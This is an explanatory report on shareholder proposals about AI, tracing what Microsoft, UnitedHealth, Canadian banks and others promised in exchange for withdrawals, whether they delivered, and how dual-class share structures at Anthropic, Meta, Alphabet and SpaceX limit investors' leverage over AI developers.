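Some investors are now filing proposals to protect the right to file them. The conservative National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) filed proposals to preserve shareholders' access to the ballot at Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, by the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov (2026), reports that the NLPC began before the SEC published its plan.

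Microsoft settled in September 2026 and agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC decides (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The deal could help investors with very different politics from NLPC's. If the human rights proposal fails on December 8, for example, the nuns should be able to file it again for the next annual meeting, even if the SEC has abolished the rule by then.

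But the deal probably protects only one more annual meeting, because Microsoft holds it in December and the current rule already covered the 2026 meeting. An investor who negotiates a three-year promise from Microsoft in 2027 can't count on being able to file again if the company breaks it in the second year.

Outsiders can check part of Microsoft's promise. If the company leaves a proposal off the 2027 ballot, the investor who filed it can say so publicly. The two sides may still disagree about whether the proposal qualified, as Microsoft and Chevedden did in 2025, and SEC staff no longer settle such disputes. If Microsoft broke its promise after the SEC abolished the rule, NLPC couldn't rely on filing again and might have to sue for breach of contract.

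## What have companies promised on AI, and what did they deliver?

Companies that settle AI proposals mostly promise to publish something about how they use or govern the technology. Public sources identify nine proposals, wholly or partly about AI, that investors withdrew in return for a known concession. In four cases outsiders can see a result, although one came roughly six months late. No company agreed to stop using or selling AI for a particular purpose.

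| Company and year | Request | Promise | Due | What appeared | Did it match the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Independent report on human rights and government contracts | Independent assessment, made public | Late 2022 | Assessment, June 2023 | Late and apparently narrower |
| Microsoft, 2022 | Report on whether its lobbying fits its principles, including on AI | Better lobbying disclosure and a chance for a committee to review it yearly | No date given | Not established | Unknown |
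| Royal Bank of Canada, 2023 | Add AI ethics to the mandates of two board committees | Disclosure of its AI principles and board oversight | At once | Five principles and an account of oversight | Yes |
| Comcast, 2024 | Report on AI use, board oversight and ethical guidelines | Better disclosure on AI use | No date reported | No matching document found | Unknown |
| Disney, 2024 | Same as Comcast | Same as Comcast | No date reported | No matching document found | Unknown |
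| UnitedHealth, 2024 | Same as Comcast | Report on guidelines, governance, guardrails, limits, complaints and review | Next quarter | Section of a sustainability report, May 2024 | On time, but some topics unconfirmed |
| CIBC, 2025 | Join Canada's voluntary code on generative AI | To join | At once | Signature announced, March 2025 | Yes, as far as joining goes |
| CVS Health, 2026 | Add AI-related cyber risk to a committee's charter and ensure expertise | More AI disclosure and steps on board expertise | No date given | Not established | Unknown |
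| Equifax, 2026 | Not given in the public summary | Disclosure on AI risks and opportunities | No date given | Not established | Unknown |

The list is almost certainly incomplete. For example, it includes no American case from the 2025 season, though there was very likely at least one.

### UnitedHealth's section on responsible AI

Investors filed an AI proposal at UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, because they worried that software was deciding who got care. The proposal cited an investigation by STAT, a medical news site, into the use of unregulated algorithms to deny treatment without patients' knowledge. According to PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, the investors wanted a public report on how the company used AI, how the board oversaw that use and what ethical guidelines the company had adopted.

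SHARE, a Canadian organisation that negotiates with companies on behalf of investors, announced in March 2024 that it had agreed to withdraw the proposal. UnitedHealth would produce a report in the next quarter on its ethical guidelines and governance, the guardrails and limits on its AI, and its mechanisms for complaints and review. The promise was more specific than the request, which hadn't mentioned limits or complaints.

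UnitedHealth met the deadline by publishing a sustainability report in May 2024 with a section on the responsible use of AI. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) describes the section in one sentence, as covering the company's uses of AI, its governance structure and principles, and details of an independent assessment of its responsible AI programme. The description doesn't mention limits or complaints, the parts a patient would care about after the company had refused a claim, though the section may well cover both.

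UnitedHealth Group's *2021 Sustainability Report* already had a section called "Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning", which described how the company used the technology and included a commitment to monitor it ethically. SHARE can therefore take credit only for whatever the company added to the 2024 section.

SHARE also wanted to be sure that UnitedHealth didn't deny coverage automatically and that, where an employee made the final decision, performance targets weren't pushing that person to accept whatever the software recommended. No report could give SHARE that assurance, because UnitedHealth could describe its governance accurately and still run a system with both faults.

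The group has since published policies that come closer to addressing these concerns. UnitedHealthcare's *AI for better care* says the group requires AI to support human-led work, not replace it. Optum, another part of the group, lists principles that include testing and monitoring AI for reliability, with a focus on human oversight. But the UnitedHealthcare statement is undated, and it is hard to tell whether the agreement with SHARE influenced either policy.

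### Comcast and Disney

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, sent similar requests to five technology and media companies for their 2024 meetings. Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros let shareholders vote, while Comcast and Disney settled with the federation.

Disney first tried to keep the proposal off its ballot, arguing that it concerned ordinary business. SEC staff (2024) rejected that argument on January 3, 2024, so Disney was facing a vote when it made its deal. Cavé and colleagues, citing the news service Responsible Investor, report that both companies committed to improving their disclosure on AI. No public account gives the wording or a date for either promise.

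A search for the promised disclosures found no document from Comcast or Disney that clearly resulted from the deal. This isn't evidence of a breach, because a company can improve its disclosure by adding a paragraph to an annual report and has no reason to label it as the result of a negotiation. The terms are so vague that it would be difficult to prove either company had failed to meet them.

Public databases are little help in finding these agreements. PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp* marks the Comcast proposal as withdrawn but gives no reason, so a reader wouldn't know there had been a promise. ICCR (2024) still lists the Disney proposal as "On Proxy", as if it had stayed on the ballot.

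Even the full report the AFL-CIO requested might have revealed little, because each company could omit proprietary information. Rinkerman (2025), in *AI Proxy Wars*, argues that this exception "very substantially limits" what such a report can reveal, since trade secrets and confidentiality agreements are likely to cover many details of a company's AI. Rinkerman, a lawyer, is sceptical of these proposals, but his point also applies to UnitedHealth, whose investors allowed the same exception.

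### Microsoft's two promises

Microsoft's human rights review produced the most substantial document on the list. The nuns who filed the 2021 proposal were worried about surveillance. They cited the company's contracts with American immigration agencies and a system it maintains for New York's police that combines cameras, licence plate readers and radiation sensors.

Microsoft agreed to the human rights review that the investors had asked for. According to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the law firm Foley Hoag would carry out the review, consult the communities most affected and keep editorial control, though it would design the structure of the report with Microsoft. Open MIC, a non-profit that runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies, had helped to write the investors' proposal.

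Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* came out in June 2023, about six months late. It also seems to cover less than Microsoft had promised. Microsoft's press statement, quoted in Fortune, referred to law enforcement, immigration enforcement "and other government contracts", but the assessment concentrated on American police and immigration agencies. Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft assess its military contracts, and shareholders wrote in a later filing that the company had not publicly confirmed doing so.

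It is less clear whether the consultation happened as promised. Open MIC says the assessors interviewed human rights groups, socially responsible investors, government officials and Microsoft's own staff. Its summary doesn't mention people from the affected communities, but it may be incomplete.

Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* called the results "extremely disappointing". The dispute is about how responsible Microsoft is for what its customers do. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. A company that is only "directly linked" to the harm, for example through a customer, should use its influence to reduce it. Foley Hoag considered Microsoft's cloud services at most "directly linked" to harm, comparing them to building materials that a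 buyer can use for any purpose.

Open MIC objected that the assessors had ignored more recent UN guidance for technology companies. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to a harm through how it designs, promotes or sells a product, or by failing to act on risks it should have known about. If the assessors had applied it, Microsoft might have had a duty to help the people harmed.

Open MIC has a good case on the guidance, but an independent assessor must be free to reach conclusions that investors dislike. The UN principles leave room for judgement, and Foley Hoag's human rights team had helped to draft them. Microsoft kept its main promise, which was to commission and publish a review. It hadn't promised to follow the review's recommendations, and the investors had no say over its conclusions.

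Microsoft's second promise, in November 2022, was much weaker than the request. An order of nuns had asked for a public report on whether the company's lobbying matched its principles on subjects such as AI, human rights and racial justice. The report was also to include a plan for dealing with the risks of any mismatch. A similar proposal had won 38 percent of the vote the year before, so Microsoft had some reason to settle.

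According to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022), Microsoft agreed to explain its lobbying more clearly, including how that lobbying fitted the company's policies. It also agreed to give its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee "the opportunity" to review its lobbying every year. The announcement doesn't mention the plan for dealing with mismatches between the two.

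Microsoft would keep the second part of this promise even if the committee declined the opportunity every year. The first part has no due date and doesn't name a document, so an outsider would have to compare Microsoft's lobbying pages before and after the deal and decide whether they had improved enough. Even if Microsoft fully kept both parts, this wouldn't make any AI system safer, except perhaps indirectly, if Microsoft stopped lobbying against rules it claimed to support.

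### CVS Health and Equifax

In the CVS Health agreement, a few changes of wording softened the original request. CVS is introducing AI "health agents" that can analyse a patient's laboratory results, insurance claims and data from wearable devices. Open MIC was concerned about cyberattacks and pointed out that the charter of the board's audit committee, which oversees cybersecurity, didn't mention AI, and that no director appeared to have credentials in AI or cybersecurity.

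According to PRI's *Cybersecurity Defenses for AI-Enabled Threats at CVS Health Corp*, the proposal asked the board to add AI-related cybersecurity risk to the committee's charter and to "ensure" that the committee's directors had enough expertise in cybersecurity or AI.

ICCR reports that CVS agreed to expand its AI disclosure and "take additional steps to help ensure" adequate expertise on the board. The summary says nothing about the charter. The expertise could now belong to any director, not necessarily one on the audit committee, and CVS only has to take steps towards it. A training session might be enough. (In one respect the promise is stronger, because it covers cybersecurity and AI where the proposal would have accepted either.)

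Outsiders can look for results in the directors' biographies in the next proxy statement and in the committee's charter, which is public. Adding AI to the charter would go beyond what CVS is known to have promised, so nobody can call leaving it out a breach without seeing the agreement.

Equifax promised the Nathan Cummings Foundation that it would disclose information on improvements in its AI governance, the technology's risks and value to the business, and its effects on people. Those effects could matter a great deal because lenders, employers and landlords use Equifax's data to make decisions about individuals. But ICCR's summary omits how much the company will publish and when. It also omits the original request, so readers can't tell what the foundation gave up.

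Both agreements date from the 2026 season. A company that intends to keep such a promise might still wait for its next annual report, so it is too early to conclude anything from the companies' silence.

### Canadian banks

Canadian cases can be easier to follow because some banks publish their replies to proposals that investors have withdrawn. CIBC's *Proxy Circular* (2025), the Canadian equivalent of a proxy statement, prints three withdrawn proposals in full, each with the board's response, so anyone can compare the request with what the bank did. American companies normally leave withdrawn proposals out of their proxy statements.

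Two of the three proposals came from MÉDAC, a Quebec investor rights group. One of these asked the bank to join the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI. MÉDAC was unusually direct about catastrophic risk, citing AI leaders' warning that the technology could cause human extinction and saying the need to act had probably become more urgent since.

CIBC answered that it was now a signatory to Canada's voluntary AI code, and CIBC (2025) announced this on March 25. Outsiders can check such claims because the government also announces who has signed. The Government of Canada's *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2024), for example, announced ten new signatories. CIBC did exactly what MÉDAC had asked, but the bank already had its own AI principles and risk process and might have signed without the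 proposal.

MÉDAC's wider campaign went less well. According to MoneySense's *Shareholders push for ethical AI use at Canada’s biggest companies*, the group sent the proposal to 14 companies and withdrew it at five or more after productive talks. Many of the banks told MÉDAC they would sign soon, but only CIBC had signed when the article appeared. It isn't clear which banks said this, or whether any of them got a withdrawal in return. None of them had broken a promise, because "soon" set no deadline.

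Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) had settled a different request two years earlier. According to PRI's *Artificial intelligence at Royal Bank of Canada*, a shareholder asked the board to add the ethical use of AI to the mandates of its governance and risk committees. In response, the bank published five principles for responsible AI and explained how the board and its risk committee already oversaw the subject. The available accounts don't mention any change to the mandates.

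The RBC case offers some evidence that filing a proposal made a difference. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, had been asking the bank to publish its AI principles since 2020, and in 2021 RBC said it would consider this. The five principles already existed in an internal paper and on the website of Borealis AI, the bank's research centre, but RBC disclosed them only after the shareholder filed the proposal in 2023. The timing suggests that the proposal prompted the disclosure, although two and a half years of private conversation may have made RBC more willing to publish.

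Federated Hermes had also wanted one director to take responsibility for AI. In June 2023 RBC said that no single director had that role and that it relied on the whole board. Federated Hermes still decided that RBC had "sufficiently addressed" oversight and judged its request substantially met. That may be reasonable, but an outsider judging RBC against the 2020 request would have rated it lower.

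Other shareholders soon wanted more disclosure. PRI's *Regulating AI to put humans first at Royal Bank of Canada* describes a later proposal for a report on how the bank checks the output of its AI systems and trains the people who use them. McIntyre reports in The Logic, a Canadian news site, that investors sought similar disclosures from three other large banks. The banks replied that their existing risk controls covered AI and that more detail would repeat other reports or give away sensitive information.

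### Withdrawals with no known promise

Investors have withdrawn at least seven other AI proposals for which no promise is on record. They may have withdrawn some unilaterally and others after private assurances.

Four of the proposals were at other Canadian banks, where investors made almost the same request about committee mandates as at RBC. PRI's *Artificial Intelligence at National Bank of Canada* lists the proposal as withdrawn and gives no reason. PRI's entries for Bank of Montreal, Toronto-Dominion Bank and Bank of Nova Scotia do the same. RBC's reply contained a real, if modest, disclosure, so the other four banks' replies might contain something similar.

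Two more proposals concerned Canada's voluntary code. PRI's *Advanced Generative AI Systems and Code of Conduct* covers one at Laurentian Bank, which is probably among the withdrawals that MoneySense counted. PRI's *AI AND CODE OF CONDUCT at Power Corporation of Canada* covers the other. That proposal asked Power Corporation, a holding company with insurance and asset management businesses, to either join the code or adopt an equivalent policy that was "public and verifiable", with a progress report every year. No other request among these cases explicitly asked for verifiability. The investor withdrew the proposal, and the public record doesn't show what, if anything, the company offered.

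The seventh was at Apple, where the British group Tulipshare had asked how AI and the growing use of data centres would affect the company's long-term energy strategy (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *Apple Shareholders Stunted*). Apple told the SEC that the proposal tried to micromanage the company. SEC staff had by then stopped ruling on such arguments, and Tulipshare withdrew the proposal. Grogan-Fenn thinks the SEC's change probably influenced some of the withdrawals at Apple that season. If Apple could leave the proposal out of its proxy statement anyway, Tulipshare had very little to offer in return for a promise.

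Apple reached what Grogan-Fenn calls an "accord" with the American Family Association, which had asked for a report on the company's decisions about software that identifies child sexual abuse material. The table omits this deal because such software may or may not use AI and the article doesn't give the terms.

SHARE won a clearer concession from a large Canadian software company, apparently without filing a proposal. The company amended its board's charter to cover AI and agreed to say more about the technology in its annual sustainability report. SHARE told MoneySense about the deal but wouldn't name the company. The company may have kept its promise in full, and both documents may be online, but people outside the talks can't check without knowing which company it is.

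### Is any of these an AI safety commitment?

Eight of the nine deals in the table include a promise to publish something. Two also concern board oversight. CVS agreed to take steps on expertise, and Microsoft agreed to give a committee a yearly opportunity to review lobbying. Only CIBC's deal involves testing AI systems. None sets new limits on what a company may use AI for, though UnitedHealth agreed to describe the limits it already has.

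On a generous reading, two of the deals are AI safety commitments, meaning promises to limit harm from AI systems.

CIBC signed the Canadian code, whose signatories promise to build protections into their AI tools, track any harm the tools cause, and use adversarial testing (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). These are real safety measures, but MÉDAC negotiated for a signature without securing a particular test. Several companies told MÉDAC that the code was mainly meant for firms that develop AI. MÉDAC disagreed, pointing to signatories that don't develop any. CIBC's press release summarises the code as accountability, fairness, transparency and privacy, and doesn't mention adversarial testing.

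A signature on a voluntary code can also be temporary. In the same circular, CIBC said it had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group it joined in 2021. InvestNow, an investor that wanted the bank to leave, withdrew its proposal after talks. CIBC settled MÉDAC's proposal by signing the AI code, but MÉDAC can't be sure how long the bank will remain a signatory.

The other candidate is Microsoft's 2021 assessment, an outside review of possible harm from products that included AI. Foley Hoag read policies and internal documents and interviewed people. By Open MIC's account of the method, the firm did not test any AI system, and Microsoft did not promise to change a product or turn away a customer.

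Harrington Investments sought a firmer limit at the same annual meeting, proposing that Microsoft stop selling facial recognition technology to any government agency. Microsoft agreed to the review, while the proposed ban stayed on the agenda for a vote. This fits the pattern in climate proposals, where companies settle requests for information more often than requests to change their operations.

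The companies that made these deals are mostly users of AI, not its leading developers. Cavé and colleagues counted 23 AI proposals at American companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft received most of them, but investors withdrew only three, at Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth.

### How much can nine cases prove?

Even a perfect record would prove little with so few promises. Suppose companies break a fraction f of their AI promises, and whether one company keeps its word has no bearing on the others. The chance that companies keep all n promises in a sample is then (1 − f)^n. A high failure rate makes a perfect record unlikely, and statisticians commonly rule out rates that would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest rate that survives:

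f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If companies had kept five promises out of five, the true rate of broken promises could still be as high as about 45 percent. If they had kept ten out of ten, it could still be as high as about 26 percent. Investors would need 29 kept promises and no broken ones to show that companies break fewer than one in ten.

The AI record is smaller than any of these, with visible results for four of the nine deals. If all four count as kept, the failure rate could still be as high as 53 percent. If Microsoft's late and narrower assessment counts as a failure, the rate could be as high as about 75 percent.

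RBC and CIBC barely test follow-through, since both had acted by the time they published their replies to the withdrawn proposals. This suits investors, who don't have to trust the company, but it provides little evidence of whether companies keep promises that fall due later. Only UnitedHealth and Microsoft had a deadline and a result the public can see. If both kept their promises, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of broken promises would be 78 percent.

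Even if companies turned out to have kept all nine promises, including those in the other five deals, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 28 percent. In Ceres's study of climate promises from 2021, companies did not fully or mostly keep 27 percent of them. So a perfect record on these nine wouldn't show, at this standard of proof, that companies keep AI promises more reliably than climate ones.

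These calculations also treat the data as better than they are, because the promises are neither independent nor a random sample. Two came from Microsoft, and the AFL-CIO negotiated two others. The visible cases probably lean towards success, since a company that publishes what it promised leaves a document for people to find, while one that does nothing may leave no trace.

The sample is even smaller for safety. CIBC's signature is the only deal on the list that commits a company to testing AI, and the public has seen no test results. There are no observed cases of a company keeping or breaking such a promise, so we can't estimate the failure rate.

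## Can investors win such promises from the leading AI developers?

Investors have won very little so far. Microsoft is the only leading AI developer known to have promised anything in return for investors withdrawing an AI proposal. It agreed in 2021 to publish an outside human rights assessment and in 2022 to explain its lobbying better. Neither promise required it to test or change a model.

A board has more reason to bargain if it could lose the vote on a proposal, or if strong support for the proposal would embarrass it. Both depend on who owns the shares and how many votes each share carries.

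| Developer | Listed? | Who can decide a shareholder vote | Known promises in return for withdrawing an AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | No single holder | Two, in 2021 and 2022 |
| Amazon | Yes | No single holder | None |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | None |
| Meta | Yes | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes, since 2026 | Elon Musk has outsized voting power | None |
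| Anthropic | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Seven co-founders | None |
| OpenAI | Apparently not | It has no public shareholders | None |

### Votes at Microsoft and Amazon

Each share of Microsoft or Amazon carries one vote, and nobody owns close to a majority. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), investors unaffiliated with the company held $3.6 trillion of its stock at the end of 2025. An AI proposal could pass at either company if the big fund managers supported it, but none of the proposals below came close to passing at these companies or at the two founder-controlled ones.

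| Meeting | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where it gets data for AI | About 36% |
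| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks, including misuse of AI | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of how its AI uses data | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |

The December 2025 figures come from Microsoft's official results (2025). At the same meeting, 27.5 percent of votes supported a report on the company's data operations in places with serious human rights problems. So the proposals with the most support that year concerned human rights and surveillance. Most of the proposals in the table asked for a report, and none asked the company to test a model for dangerous abilities or to delay releasing one.

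Shareholder support for proposals asking Microsoft to disclose more about AI data fell from about 36 percent to 13 percent in a year. The two proposals were not identical, but a fall that large makes it hard for investors to pressure a board with the prospect of next year's vote.

Threatening directors has not worked any better. Sandra Peterson, the Microsoft director John Chevedden campaigned against in 2025, won 96.8 percent of the vote.

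### Microsoft's human rights due diligence

The most contested AI proposal at Microsoft concerns human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes to find and prevent abuses connected with its business. Investors asked the board to report on how well these checks prevent, identify and address customers' misuse of Microsoft's AI and cloud services in violation of human rights or the laws of war.

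The 2025 version, reproduced in PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, relied mainly on reports that Israel's military had used Microsoft's technology in attacks on Palestinians. Microsoft had already responded to those reports that May, saying that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It didn't name the firm or the methods, and it conceded that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

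The Guardian then reported that an Israeli military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a second review, which confirmed the report, and ended one contract with the unit. This is good evidence for the investors' argument, because Microsoft's first review had found nothing and a newspaper had to uncover the problem.

Microsoft's partial defence is that the newspaper had information the company couldn't access. A cloud provider that routinely read its customers' files would create its own privacy problem. But this lack of access also limits what any promise about customers' conduct could achieve, because Microsoft can't prevent misuse it can't detect.

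The proposal won 26.3 percent of the vote on December 5, 2025, with 1.34 billion votes for and 3.74 billion against. Just over 1.2 billion opposing votes would have had to switch sides for it to pass. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, puts average support for all shareholder proposals in 2026 at 27.9 percent, slightly above this result. But the proposal won more than three times the 7.9 percent that AI proposals averaged in the 2026 season.

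In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review. It also announced stricter human rights checks on its work with national security agencies, according to the German report *Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026). Microsoft made this change without a withdrawal, and it may be bigger than any change on AI that investors have won from the company by withdrawing a proposal. Reporters, employees and investors had all been pressing the company, so nobody can say how much the 26 percent vote contributed.

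Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that Microsoft had promised to share the review's factual findings but then published a summary without the methods or specific findings. The group also said that the planned improvements had no deadlines. An outsider therefore can't tell when Microsoft should have finished them.

An order of nuns, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, refiled the proposal for the 2026 meeting. In the version posted by IPJC, a Catholic justice centre, the wording of the request is unchanged, but the supporting argument now also cites the confirmed surveillance case and concerns about American immigration enforcement. Microsoft has said it does not believe the immigration agency uses its cloud for mass surveillance, but some employees have filed internal ethics reports about the agency's use of it.

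The nuns and their 55 co-filers own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, compared with $80 million for the 60 filers in 2025. That is still less than 0.01% of the company, so their leverage comes almost entirely from other investors who might vote with them.

The two main voting advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, have advised investors to oppose two Israel-related human rights proposals at Microsoft. The due diligence proposal is almost certainly one of them. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and the investor group JLens welcomed the advice in a statement carried by Targeted News Service on December 5, 2026. Jewish investors are on both sides of the dispute, since members of the Jewish Investor Network co-filed the due diligence proposal.

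Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the meeting for December 8, 2026, so there was no result as of December 5. If this counts as the second vote on the subject, a federal rule lets the company exclude repeat proposals unless this one gets at least 15 percent of the vote. Microsoft has separately agreed to preserve investors' right to submit proposals through 2027, even if the SEC repeals Rule 14a-8.

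### What Microsoft settles instead

Two months before the 2025 vote, Microsoft settled a very different proposal. Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative Christian legal group, said the company was denying its charity discount on software to some religious and conservative non-profits. They included ADF itself, groups that for religious reasons don't hire LGBTQ people, and pregnancy centres that don't offer abortions.

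Investors represented by ADF planned to ask for a report on Microsoft's discounts for non-profits. They got an explanation and a change of practice, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, facing conservative pressure, disavows religion bias* (2025). Microsoft stated that non-profits don't have to attest to non-discrimination to get the discount and won't have to in future. The agreement also said that no blanket rule excluded pregnancy centres. Microsoft told Bloomberg that a small number of eligible groups had not been receiving the discount and that it had fixed this.

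The signed agreement was dated October 10, 2025. Microsoft's proxy statement, published on October 21, did not include the proposal. The public learned of the agreement only in mid-November, when Bloomberg reported it and identified the investor behind the proposal as Patron Partners, a Houston financial firm.

Microsoft had political and legal reasons for this settlement. The Trump administration was attacking corporate diversity policies, and ADF had already won settlements from two other technology companies it had sued over similar discounts. In November, after the agreement but before it became public, Florida's attorney general warned Microsoft of possible legal action on the same subject. Fear of a high vote probably doesn't explain the settlement, since proposals about censorship, a common concern of conservative investors, won less than 1 percent at that year's meeting.

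The promise was also easy for Microsoft to make. It could restore a few discounts without losing an important customer or changing a product, and it said those groups should have been eligible anyway. Stricter checks on military customers would be harder, because Microsoft could lose large contracts and would have to learn more about what those customers do.

Investors would find a safety promise easiest to obtain if, like the discounts, it cost the company little and there was some pressure from outside the shareholder meeting. A promise to publish the results of tests a developer already runs might qualify, but a promise to delay a profitable model would not.

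### Meta, Alphabet and the vote at Palantir

Outside shareholders can't win a vote at Meta that Zuckerberg opposes. He controls about 60 percent of the votes through shares that carry extra votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes in the same way.

Founder control also hides how other investors voted. Suppose a founder casts a fraction c of all the votes, all against a proposal, and a fraction s of the other votes support it. The official result is then

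support = (1 − c) × s

If Zuckerberg casts 60 percent of all votes at Meta and opposes a proposal, it receives 20 percent of the total when half of the other votes support it. By the same arithmetic, the 17 percent vote in 2024 for a proposal on misinformation implies support from roughly 42 percent of the other votes.

This makes it harder to bring a proposal back. At Meta, a proposal needs 37.5 percent of the votes Zuckerberg doesn't control to meet the 15 percent threshold after a second vote, and 62.5 percent of them to meet the 25 percent threshold after a third. If Meta's outside shareholders were as supportive as Microsoft's shareholders were of the due diligence proposal, the official result would be about 10.5 percent, and Meta could exclude the proposal after its second vote.

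Campaigners therefore often report support among outside investors alone. One of the nuns supporting the Microsoft proposal said 56 percent of outside investors had recently voted for a human rights impact assessment at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for armed forces and immigration agencies. Palantir's three founders have special shares that can give them just under half of the votes. If insiders cast half of the votes and opposed the proposal, and 56 percent of the other votes supported it, the official result would be 28 percent.

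The adjusted figure comes from a group that filed the proposal, and it is a fair measure of what outside investors want if the group correctly identified the insiders and their votes. It could embarrass a company that cares what its other shareholders think. But the proposal failed, and Palantir's founders can protect its directors from the investors who supported the proposal.

### Which votes Anthropic sold to the public

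Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers can't outvote its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, while a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares exist.

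Public shareholders can't choose any of the directors either. The general vote elects only three of the seven, and the founders have enough votes to decide all three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

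Public votes could matter if the founders disagreed. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. A safety proposal that divided the founders could then pass with public support. Investors can't count on this, and the founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, which would count in that split.

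The founders' control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share. Public shareholders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect the majority. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Giving shareholders so little power may be good for safety, because most of them want a return on their money and could easily push for faster releases and less testing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But the same structure lets the founders refuse a request for more caution, which leaves the public having to trust them and the trustees.

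### When Anthropic's shareholders could file

An investor who bought Anthropic stock at the offering can't file a proposal under Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, assuming the SEC doesn't carry out its plan to repeal the rule. To file then, the investor must have held at least $25,000 of stock for the whole year, or about 300 shares at the offering price of $83. Someone with $15,000 of stock would have to wait until November 2028, and someone with $2,000 until November 2029. If Anthropic holds its annual meetings in spring, the first vote on a proposal from one of these investors would come in 2028.

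People who owned shares before the offering might qualify sooner. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the earlier arrangement, in which common shareholders elected two directors and holders of voting preferred shares elected one. Some employees and early investors have therefore owned voting stock for years.

The rule requires continuous ownership of securities that can vote on the proposal, but doesn't explicitly require them to have been listed on a stock exchange throughout. An early employee who kept the same voting shares therefore has a reasonable argument that ownership before the offering counts. An investor whose preferred shares became Class A shares at the offering has a weaker argument, because Anthropic could say that the preferred shares were a different security. SEC staff no longer settle such questions, so the investor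 might have to go to court.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside investors, can't file proposals there based on their main holdings. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, but both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Persuading Amazon's board to take AI safety seriously therefore wouldn't give Amazon's shareholders a vote at Anthropic.

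Amazon, Google and the suppliers that bought Class N shares could still ask for safety measures privately. Some of the suppliers also have contracts that control when Anthropic can draw financing. Zinner notes that these contracts give them rights their shares don't, but that having those rights doesn't show any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A promise made privately in this way would be even harder for outsiders to discover than an ordinary withdrawal agreement, because there would be no proposal to withdraw.

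### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX shares trade on Nasdaq under the symbol SPCX, and the company's share structure gives Musk significant voting power, as Webull reported. SpaceX listed only in 2026, so people who bought shares at its offering face the same one-year wait.

Texas law could create a much bigger obstacle. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 1057, lets listed companies based in Texas opt into stricter limits on shareholder proposals. To submit one, a shareholder must own at least $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares, hold it for six months, and seek support from holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. Most orders of nuns couldn't meet those terms. It isn't settled whether such a law can block a proposal that satisfies the federal Rule 14a-8, but repealing that rule would remove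 this potential barrier for companies.

OpenAI has no public shareholders who could file a proposal. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its own offering document by the time Anthropic sold shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), but OpenAI was apparently still unlisted in early December. If it listed in 2027, investors who bought at the offering couldn't file until 2028.

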